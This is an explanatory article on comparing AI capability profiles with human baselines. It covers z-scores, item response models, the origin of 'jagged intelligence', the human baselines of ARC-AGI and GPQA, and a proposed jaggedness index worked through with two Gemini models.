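# Comparing AI capability profiles with human baselines

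## What a capability profile is and how a human baseline enters it

A capability profile is a set of scores for one AI system, with one score for each ability on a list. Each ability, such as reasoning or visual perception, is a dimension of the profile. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. The baseline shows whether a system that scores 70%, for example, did better than most of those people or worse than nearly all of them. Interest in such comparisons grew in the 2020s, as developers released systems whose strengths and weaknesses did not match those of any familiar type of person. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the leading models as expert at many hard tasks but unable to do some that most people find simple.

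### What an average leaves out

A single score summarizes a person's abilities tolerably well because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. Somebody who reads well probably reasons well too, so a school can learn a fair amount from one test. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on large language models in The Yale Review, skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar problems in humans but not in current AI. This claim is about whether a single system's success at one task predicts its success at a similar task. Whether better models are better at all kinds of tasks is a separate question.

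In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) shows how an average can mislead users. He compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it has mastered. The longer the span between pylons, the more the planks sag. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate 6 metres would wrongly judge the bridge safe from the 5-metre average. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every step safer, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer spans. The model is theoretical, and the 80% figure assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, but the example shows how average performance can rise while the pattern of weak spots stays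 the same.

Averaging also assumes that scores on different tests are in comparable units. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, warned psychologists that the scales in a profile are generally not comparable with one another. For example, an AI system might score 70% on a test of everyday pictures, where people average 90%, and 40% on a chemistry test, where people average 20%. The raw scores suggest that the system is better with pictures, but compared with people it is worse with pictures and better at chemistry. Averaging the two tests hides these differences, because the system and people both come to 55%.

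The usual remedy is the z-score, the distance from the human average counted in human standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of individual scores from their average):

z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

If the human standard deviation is 5 points on the picture test and 10 on the chemistry test, the system's z-scores are (70 − 90) / 5 = −4 and (40 − 20) / 10 = +2. This reverses the order of the raw scores, because the system is far below the human average with pictures and well above it in chemistry.

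A percentile, the share of the human sample that a system outperforms, is easier to read than a z-score. If human scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a system with a z-score of +2 outperforms about 97.7% of people, and one at −4 outperforms only about 3 in 100,000. A sample of a few hundred people is too small to confirm the second figure, and real scores often depart from the curve. Scores on the picture test must depart from it, because a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the average. No system can therefore score above +2 on that test, however good its vision, while the chemistry test allows scores up to +8. A peak in a profile may be low because the test had too few hard questions.

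Both z-scores and percentiles are norm-referenced, meaning that other test-takers' scores define the scale. The −4 partly reflects how similar people's scores are on the picture test. If their standard deviation had been 20, the same 20-point shortfall would have been −1. People differ little on tasks that nearly everyone can do, so a machine's failures on such tasks look especially large. The choice of people matters as much. Against chemists who average 60% with a standard deviation of 10, the system's +2 in chemistry becomes −2. Any statement of the result should therefore include the reference population, the group that the baseline is meant to represent.

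Criterion-referenced scales instead define a score by what a task demands, as a driving test does when it requires the candidate to park between two cars, however well other candidates do. A system could score four standard deviations below the human average at reading handwriting and still read well enough to sort post. The norm-referenced score is useful for finding where people remain ahead, but deciding whether the system can sort post requires a criterion-referenced one.

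### Level, scatter and shape

Psychologists were comparing profiles of people long before anyone drew them for machines. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, follows Raymond Cattell's 1949 division of a profile into level, scatter and shape. Level is the mean of the scores, scatter is how widely they spread, and shape, in the version Budescu adopts, is their rank order. A profile with ten dimensions can have more than 3.6 million shapes.

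Three imaginary systems have z-scores for language, memory and vision. System A scores +1, 0 and −1. System B scores +3, +2 and +1, which is the same shape and scatter at a higher level. System C scores −1, 0 and +1, which is the same level and scatter as A but the reverse shape. Cronbach and Gleser's measure of dissimilarity adds up the squared differences between corresponding scores. It is 12 for A and B and 8 for A and C, so by this measure C is more similar to A. By correlation, B is more similar, with +1 for A and B and −1 for A and C, but correlation ignores the fact that B scores two standard deviations higher than A in every area. Any index of this kind leaves out some information, and readers need to know what it omits. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, for instance, measures scatter but not level or shape.

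On a z-score scale, the average person's profile is a flat line at zero by definition, but no real person has that profile. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that humans have uneven skills too, so they use groups of people as the baseline.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A percentage of correct answers depends on the test-taker and also on how hard the questions happen to be. Item response models separate the two. An item is a single question or task, and the simplest model of this family, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch introduced, gives the chance P that a test-taker gets it right:

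P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and P depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, P is one half. A system with ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering an item of difficulty −1 correctly and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The same system would therefore score about 88% on a test made up of the easier items and about 27% on a test made up of the harder ones. The plot of P against ability is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest where ability equals difficulty.

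The model assigns each item one difficulty that holds for every test-taker, so the same items should be harder for weak and strong students alike, even if the strong students solve more of them. It is doubtful that people and machines share this ordering, which researchers can check with formal tests of measurement invariance. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, argues that a task's difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people find hard to do in their heads. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but algorithms caught up only in the 2010s.

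### Where the word "jagged" came from

Moravec made this observation before the term existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible. The contrast came from laboratory experience. *The Universal Robot* recounts that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

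Moravec later described the same mismatch using computers as the baseline. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, he treated the potential of computers as uniform and human competence as an uneven landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Whether humans or machines look uneven depends on whose abilities are used as the baseline.

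The current word, "jagged", comes from a field experiment. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. On 18 tasks within the model's capabilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced better results. On a managerial task chosen to be beyond its capabilities, those with AI were 19% less likely to find the correct solution. The "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between these two kinds of task, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to knowledge workers can fall on either side. The experiment is good evidence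 that the consultants could not tell where the boundary was, but it does not map the boundary, because it measured people working with a model and included only one task outside the frontier.

"Jagged intelligence" followed in July 2024. Press accounts credit the term to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who used it on social media to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants study, replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. In an explanation quoted by The Indian Express, Karpathy made the human baseline explicit, saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically,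 in both cases "by human standards".

The word has since spread to related phenomena. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists uses of it for larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, accuracy that falls when a model spends more steps on reasoning, and performance that collapses as problems grow more complex. Gans applies it to differences in performance between near-identical prompts. Studying any of these doesn't require testing people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) stays closer to Karpathy's use, applying the word to AI that is good at tasks individual humans find very difficult but stumbles on seemingly easy ones.

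Morris and colleagues define jaggedness in a way that suits comparison with a human baseline, calling it "an inherently anthropocentric concept". In their definition, a model is smooth if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches the human one, and jagged only to the extent that it departs from that pattern. A system can therefore be superhuman in every dimension and still perfectly smooth, provided that it exceeds people by the same margin throughout. A new sample of people can also change a system's jaggedness without any change to the system.

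### Abilities, skills and tasks in use

Evaluators have to choose what a capability profile includes before they can score it. Morris and colleagues distinguish cognitive abilities, practical skills and "deployed impacts", the tasks for which people use AI. The choice determines how many assumptions must hold for a score to mean what its label implies.

That burden is heaviest for cognitive abilities, because nobody observes memory or reasoning directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the founding text on the subject, uses the example of a hypothetical test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness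 to anxiety needs further evidence. X should also correlate with ratings of tenseness and with other anxiety scales, and it should not correlate with social class or career plans, which would point to academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people. Evidence that a test is valid for people does not establish that it is valid for a machine, because tests written for humans rest on unstated assumptions about who is taking them. The Yale Review essay identifies one such assumption, that the test-taker has not memorised large portions of the internet.

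A list of cognitive abilities is short and principled. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities, has some ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to show on a page. Such a list suits questions about general intelligence and how close a system has come to it. Its weakness, according to Morris and colleagues, is that it may omit abilities that machines have and people lack, and that a hospital or a ministry cannot tell from a high score in "memory" what the system will be useful for.

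A profile of practical skills, such as coding, writing or mathematics, helps people choose a tool, and many benchmarks already test these skills. A test made of real coding tasks also requires less inference than a test of reasoning, because it directly measures the behaviour of interest. The main concern is whether the tasks are a fair sample of the work, which Cronbach and Meehl call content validity. It is also hard to decide how many skills to include. The US government's occupational database lists 232 work activities and the European Commission's classification lists about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection is somewhat arbitrary. The list also becomes outdated as schools and employers adapt to AI.

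Records of actual use are closest to economic consequences, which makes them attractive to policymakers. They always lag, because people must adopt a system before anyone can count what they do with it. The value of a task also varies with time and place. The records probably also overstate what the system can do, because users stop giving it tasks it keeps failing, and those weaknesses then drop out of the record.

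Who should take the test also depends on the kind of dimension. For broad cognitive abilities, a representative sample of adults is the natural reference population, and Morris and colleagues expect data on average adults to be easier to obtain. For skills with economic or safety consequences, they prefer a baseline of people who do that work. The average adult cannot write a software exploit at all, for example, so outperforming that baseline shows little about how well a model writes them.

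## The human baselines of ARC-AGI and GPQA

Two widely used benchmarks, ARC-AGI and GPQA, differ in their reference population. ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) consists of puzzles that its designers expect ordinary adults to solve, while GPQA consists of science questions that most people outside the field get wrong. Both have several published human baselines, so a model can score above one and below another.

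François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now maintains the benchmark and publishes the scores of AI systems. The benchmark has had three versions, and "human performance" means something different in each.

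### ARC-AGI-1: online workers

The usual figure for version 1 is 64.2%, from LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) in *H-ARC*. They recruited 946 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to work on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Each person received $10 for trying five randomly chosen tasks, and about ten people tried each task. On average, 64.2% of the people who tried a task solved it within three attempts, 60.2% within two and 47.8% on the first. ARC Prize (2025) later printed the 64.2% beside AI scores in a table labelled as two-attempt results. This overstated human performance by four percentage points under the two-attempt limit for AI.

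About a quarter of the workers left before finishing. Assuming they would have failed every task they skipped lowers the average to 55.9%, and assuming they would have solved every one raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range shows how much an online baseline can depend on workers who drop out. The choice of tasks also affects the baseline. An earlier estimate of 83.8% used only 40 tasks from the easier training set.

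The standard deviation reported with the 64.2% is 22.8 points, calculated across the success rates of the 400 tasks. It reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so a z-score computed with it doesn't show how far a score is from the average person relative to the variation among people. The workers' results did vary a great deal. A third of them (33.8%) solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance on each task, only about 11% would solve five out of five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of the excess at both extremes comes from people who quit after a task or two, and even five tasks are too few to measure an individual's ability accurately.

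Of the evaluation tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one person. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence of what people can do, and the average as a reflection of what a paid online worker typically does at that rate of pay. ARC Prize also had results from two people who tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a cheap setting and 88% on an expensive one, which put it above the average online worker but below those two testers. However, the workers answered the public tasks, while o3 answered the semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does send to AI companies' servers during testing. ARC Prize rates the public tasks as easier, so o3's lead over the average worker was probably larger than the difference in scores.

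### ARC-AGI-2: a panel in a conference room

For version 2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in person in 90-minute sessions (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts. The human score of 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard follows from this rule. It is the panel's combined score, so it would still be 100% if most people failed most of the tasks.

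At launch, ARC Prize gave the average individual score as 60%. Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 62% of the grids they attempted during testing, including many from tasks that the team later dropped. For the remaining tasks, the average is 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when the results are first grouped by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even these averages are too high for the semi-private tasks used to rank AI models. A chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper shows that about 4.8 people on average solved each of those tasks. Since nine or ten people typically tried each task, the post estimates that the average tester solved 53% or fewer. The 85% scored by Google's Gemini Deep Think was therefore at least 30 points above the average tester's score and 15 points below the "human" score on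 the leaderboard.

The 53% may underrate people because Chollet and colleagues counted any task that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a hard puzzle after ten seconds counted as failing it. The LessWrong post points out that paying people for each solution within a fixed time gives them a reason to skip. ARC Prize saw a few participants do this when it tested version 3, and excluded their sessions.

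Selection by panel also lets through some tasks that few people can do. If only one person in nine can solve a task, the chance that two or more of nine testers solve it is about 26%, so a designer who writes many such tasks will keep about a quarter of them. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogical reasoning tasks, reports results without this filter. Its human participants averaged 69%, and at least two participants solved each of 192 tasks (96%). The benchmark includes the other eight tasks, one of which depends on Kepler's second law, which only one of six participants knew.

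### ARC-AGI-3: counting moves

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out, without instructions, what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished on first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means only that every game met this threshold. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 plays (42%) of the 25 public games reached the end. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

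Completing a game is not enough for a high score, because ARC Prize also compares the number of actions with the number that people needed. For each level, it ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they took and picks the median player, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. If that person took h actions and the AI system took a, the system's score for the level is:

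S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The ratio of the person's actions to the system's is squared to penalize blind trial and error. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which sum to 15. If a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 in this example. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

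The cap of 1.15 lets unusually efficient play on one level make up for slower play on another. ARC Prize describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but the published formula also squares the cap, which allows 132%. This makes little difference in practice because each game's total is limited.

More importantly, people who fail a level don't affect its baseline. In one public game, only two of twelve players completed the last level, so the slower of those two sets the baseline. To score 100%, a person would have to keep pace with the successful players on every level of every game, and the typical tester falls far short. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, since its models were doing badly at the time, but 48% is plausible because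 42% of plays reach the end and the others can earn partial credit.

ARC Prize originally used an even stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player after noticing that a lucky early choice in one game could set a number of moves that no later player could match by reasoning. At the same time, it raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point.

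### The harness question

A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize argued that a system with general intelligence should cope with a new game without special help, as its human testers had, and that a score achieved with a hand-built harness partly reflects the intelligence of whoever built the harness. Its evidence for the second point was that a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

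In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official setup was itself a harmful harness. It discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, so that the model continued from a summary of earlier events. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. These settings contain no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, so ARC Prize's complaint about hand-built strategies doesn't apply to them. Even with these settings, the model scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average person.

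GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored well above it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that lets any company's model carry forward notes of its choice. On the same games, it scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning the testers requested, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but stayed at or above 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

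Press reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so the comparison combined a change of model with a change of software. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Neither the Standard harness score nor the Provider Adapter score comes from the conditions that people faced, though the Provider Adapter seems the closer match for memory. Someone who plays a game for eight minutes can remember their plan from a minute ago. The Standard harness erases the model's earlier reasoning, while the Provider Adapter preserves it. However, ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could keep exact written notes of coordinates and rules even in the Standard harness. ARC Prize also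 limited people to 30 minutes a game and counted only actions, so a model could reason at length between moves without losing points.

Astra scored above the estimated human average of 48% with both harnesses, so whether it outperforms people depends less on the harness than the 37-point gap suggests. However, the human estimate is for the public games, which ARC Prize described at launch as easier than the private ones but now describes in its testing policy as harder than the semi-private set. If the current policy is right, people would probably average more than 48% on the semi-private games, and Astra's lead in the Standard harness would be smaller. There is little doubt that Astra outperforms people with the Provider Adapter, since it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a run that scored 98.6%.

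ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder, then a program for the combat rules and another to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A suitable human baseline for these results would be a programmer at a computer.

### GPQA: which experts, on which questions

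GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would give 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field managed 34%, though they spent over half an hour on average with full access to the web.

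The GPQA expert baseline combines the scores of specialists who each answered questions in their own field, whereas a model answers all the questions. A single chemist who took the whole test would presumably score closer to the non-expert figure on most of it. A model that scores 65% has therefore matched a team of specialists, which is a stronger result than matching any one of them.

Model developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, for which expert baselines of about 70% and 81.2% are both cited. Such disagreement is likely because of how the subset was selected. It contains the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If all questions were equally hard and any expert had a 65% chance on each, two experts would both be right on about 42% of them. Those two experts would score 100% on that subset by definition,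 but a third expert who had no part in the selection would still score 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty, and the selection favours easier ones, so a new expert should score somewhat above 65% on Diamond but below 100%.

Both circulating figures fall within that range. Neither can be the original checkers' score under a strict version of the rule, so each must reflect either different experts or a looser rule. A model scoring 75% would beat the experts by one figure but not by the other. Non-experts' low scores on Diamond are also partly due to how the questions were selected, since any question that most non-experts answered correctly was excluded. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark appeared, far below either expert figure. The choice of baseline matters more for the much stronger models that followed.

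### What a baseline report should contain

These difficulties are common. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the frequent claims of "super-human" performance. They want researchers to use the same checklist when designing and reporting baselines.

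ARC-AGI-3 has one of the better-documented human baselines, but its participants were a convenience sample of people who could attend a session in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. They are not a random sample of American adults, let alone of the world's population. The number of people per game is also small. If five out of ten players finish a game, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 24% to 76%. Averaging over 25 games narrows the interval considerably, but the organisation gives no interval for its headline claim that humans solve 100%.

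*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, turns such concerns into specific requirements. A developer that uses a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It should also report their performance statistics, the test conditions, the resources available to them and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement, and explain how it was obtained. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

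Cost is the obvious objection to collecting human baselines, especially from experts. At half an hour per question, one person would need 224 hours to answer all of GPQA, and people with doctorates are expensive. Baselines of ordinary adults are cheaper than they may seem. At $115 to $140 a session, one session for each of the 486 people who tested ARC-AGI-3 comes to about $56,000 to $68,000, before bonuses, staff and rent. By comparison, the twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize reported cost about $359,000.

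Researchers can also reuse a baseline once its data are public. The estimates of 53% for ARC-AGI-2 and 48% for ARC-AGI-3 came from outsiders who reanalysed ARC Prize's published results without testing anyone. Under STREAM, researchers who find a new study too expensive can instead say so and explain the basis for their comparison, which adds a few sentences to a report.

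## The jaggedness index, a measure of unevenness

Morris and colleagues combine a system's z-scores into a jaggedness index, J, which measures how much the system's lead over people, or its lag behind them, varies across dimensions. They propose the method and leave measuring real systems to later research.

### From scores to an index

The evaluator starts by choosing the dimensions and a human baseline for each. The evaluator then converts the system's score x on each dimension i into a z-score, using the human average μ and standard deviation σ, and clips the result at a limit C:

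z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

In the paper's example, C = 3, so a z-score of 8 becomes 3, a z-score of −5 becomes −3, and scores between −3 and 3 stay the same. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman skill could outweigh the rest of the profile. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). The system's jaggedness profile is a bar chart of the clipped z-scores.

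The index is the standard deviation of the bars:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Here N is the number of dimensions, z̄′ is the mean of the clipped z-scores, and Σ is the sum over all dimensions. J is 0 if every bar has the same height, and it reaches its maximum, C, only when half of the bars are at +C and half are at −C. The trend, ΔJ, is the J of one model generation minus the J of the previous generation. A negative ΔJ means that the models' profiles are becoming more even.

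As an alternative to clipping, the paper mentions the median absolute deviation but gives no formula. The usual definition is the median distance of a set of values from their own median. Applied to a profile, it would replace J with:

J(median) = median of |zᵢ − median(z)|

A profile with z-scores of −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 10 has an ordinary standard deviation of 3.93, which clipping at 3 lowers to 1.21. The median version gives 0.5, and would stay the same if the 10 were only 1.5. It is robust because the spike's size doesn't affect it, but this is a serious drawback for anyone watching for dangerous abilities.

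An evaluator could replace σ with the median absolute deviation of the human scores. This keeps a few unusual human scores from distorting the z-scores, but it doesn't limit the effect of extreme scores by the model. It also fails when more than half of the people get the same score, such as zero on a very hard test, because the deviation is then zero and calculating the z-score requires dividing by zero.

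### The two Gemini models

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. The first, AIME 2025, is a 15-question mathematics exam for American school students who did well in an earlier contest. The second, ARC-AGI-1, tests visual reasoning, and its baseline is the online workers' average score of 64.2%.

| Test | Human average | σ used | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
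|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two dimensions, J is half the gap between the bars. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap is 1.99 + 1.02 = 3.01, so J is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 2.29 − 0.47 = 1.82, so J is 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 and J fell by 0.60, so by these figures the newer model is more capable and smoother.

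The paper uses the example to illustrate the method and does not endorse the two benchmarks. One baseline comes from strong mathematics students and the other from online workers. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME. Suppose, hypothetically, that adults average 0.5 correct answers with a standard deviation of 1. Both models would then have z-scores above 12, which clipping would cut to 3, and their J would be 2.01 and 1.26. If the evaluator set the limit at the 99th percentile instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would be 1.66. With a baseline of ordinary adults, the height of the mathematics bar would therefore depend entirely on the clipping limit, C.

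The ARC-AGI-1 figure has a different problem. Its 22.8 points measure the spread across tasks rather than people, so a z-score of −1.02 does not put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom 16% of people, contrary to what the paper suggests. In the data of LeGris and colleagues, the shares of workers who solved all or none of their tasks imply a standard deviation between people of at least 33 points, though luck accounts for some of that. Replacing 22.8 with 33 gives J values of 1.35 and 0.98, so the trend keeps its direction but ΔJ shrinks from −0.60 to −0.37.

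### Full marks and the ceiling

A system that answered everything correctly would still have an uneven profile on these tests. Its z-score would be (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50 on AIME and (100 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so J would be about 0.47. Morris and colleagues do not report this calculation, which uses the figures in their table. By the same method, a system that failed every question would have a J of about 0.52. A system with full marks on ARC-AGI-1 would have a perfectly smooth profile only if it got about three of the 15 AIME questions wrong.

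Test ceilings also affect the trend. Gemini's visual reasoning improved by 1.49 standard deviations between the two models, and its mathematics by 0.30. Had both improved by 1.49, J would have stayed at 1.50, but that would have required an AIME score of 18.4 out of 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already less than two questions from the maximum. The figures therefore can't show whether mathematical ability improved less than visual reasoning or the exam had too few hard questions to measure the full improvement. As models near full marks on a fixed set of tests, J approaches a value determined by the tests, here 0.47, however the underlying abilities change. Clipping z-scores at 3 has no effect here, because neither test allows a z-score that high.

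The obvious remedy is a test that allows higher scores. On *SciAidanBench*, the benchmark in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, a model gives one new idea after another until it repeats itself or stops making sense, so the score has no upper limit. A human baseline would need people patient enough to keep producing ideas.

### How uneven individual people are

Real people also have a J above zero, since they don't have the flat profile of the average person. The typical size of their J depends on how strongly abilities correlate.

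Suppose that a test covers N abilities, that human scores on each are z-scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation r. J² equals the average of the squared z-scores minus the square of their average. Across people, the first term averages 1. The second averages [1 + (N − 1)r] / N, which is the variance of a mean of N correlated scores. Subtracting gives:

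expected J² = (1 − r)(N − 1) / N

If r were 1, everyone's profile would be flat and J would be zero. With r = 0.5, typical unevenness (the square root of the expected J²) is 0.50 for two abilities and 0.67 for ten. Real correlations are often lower. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models with people on 13 psychological tasks, reports a correlation of 0.317 between two memory tests that 345 people took. In one test, people repeat a list of digits; in the other, they say whether each letter matches the one two or three places earlier. With that correlation, typical unevenness is 0.58 for two abilities and 0.78 for ten.

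If human scores follow the normal curve and the two tests correlate at 0.317, about 12% of people would have a J of at least 0.91, the value for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 1% would have a J of at least 1.50, the value for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the correlation is 0.5, the shares fall to 7% and 0.3%. The true correlation between a mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1 may differ from both figures, but no one can call a J of 0.91 inhuman without a comparison of this kind.

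The formula also shows why an evaluator should not compare J across lists of different lengths. Going from two dimensions to ten raises a typical person's J by about a third, even though the person hasn't changed. Narrow skills that correlate weakly with one another raise it further.

### What one number leaves out

J does not depend on which abilities are strong. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores were swapped, making it weak at mathematics and strong at visual puzzles, its J would still be 1.50. But which abilities are strong can matter a great deal for safety. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is highly persuasive but often inaccurate, and another that is skilled at cyberattacks but easy to manipulate into misuse. The two could have the same J but need different precautions, and only their profiles would show this.

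The index gives every dimension equal weight, so its value depends on which dimensions are included. If an evaluator measured Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine mathematics tests on which it scored 1.99 and one visual test on which it scored −1.02, J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90. This is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's published 0.91, even though the model would not have improved. Benchmarks for mathematics and coding are plentiful, so a profile assembled from whatever is available could easily understate unevenness.

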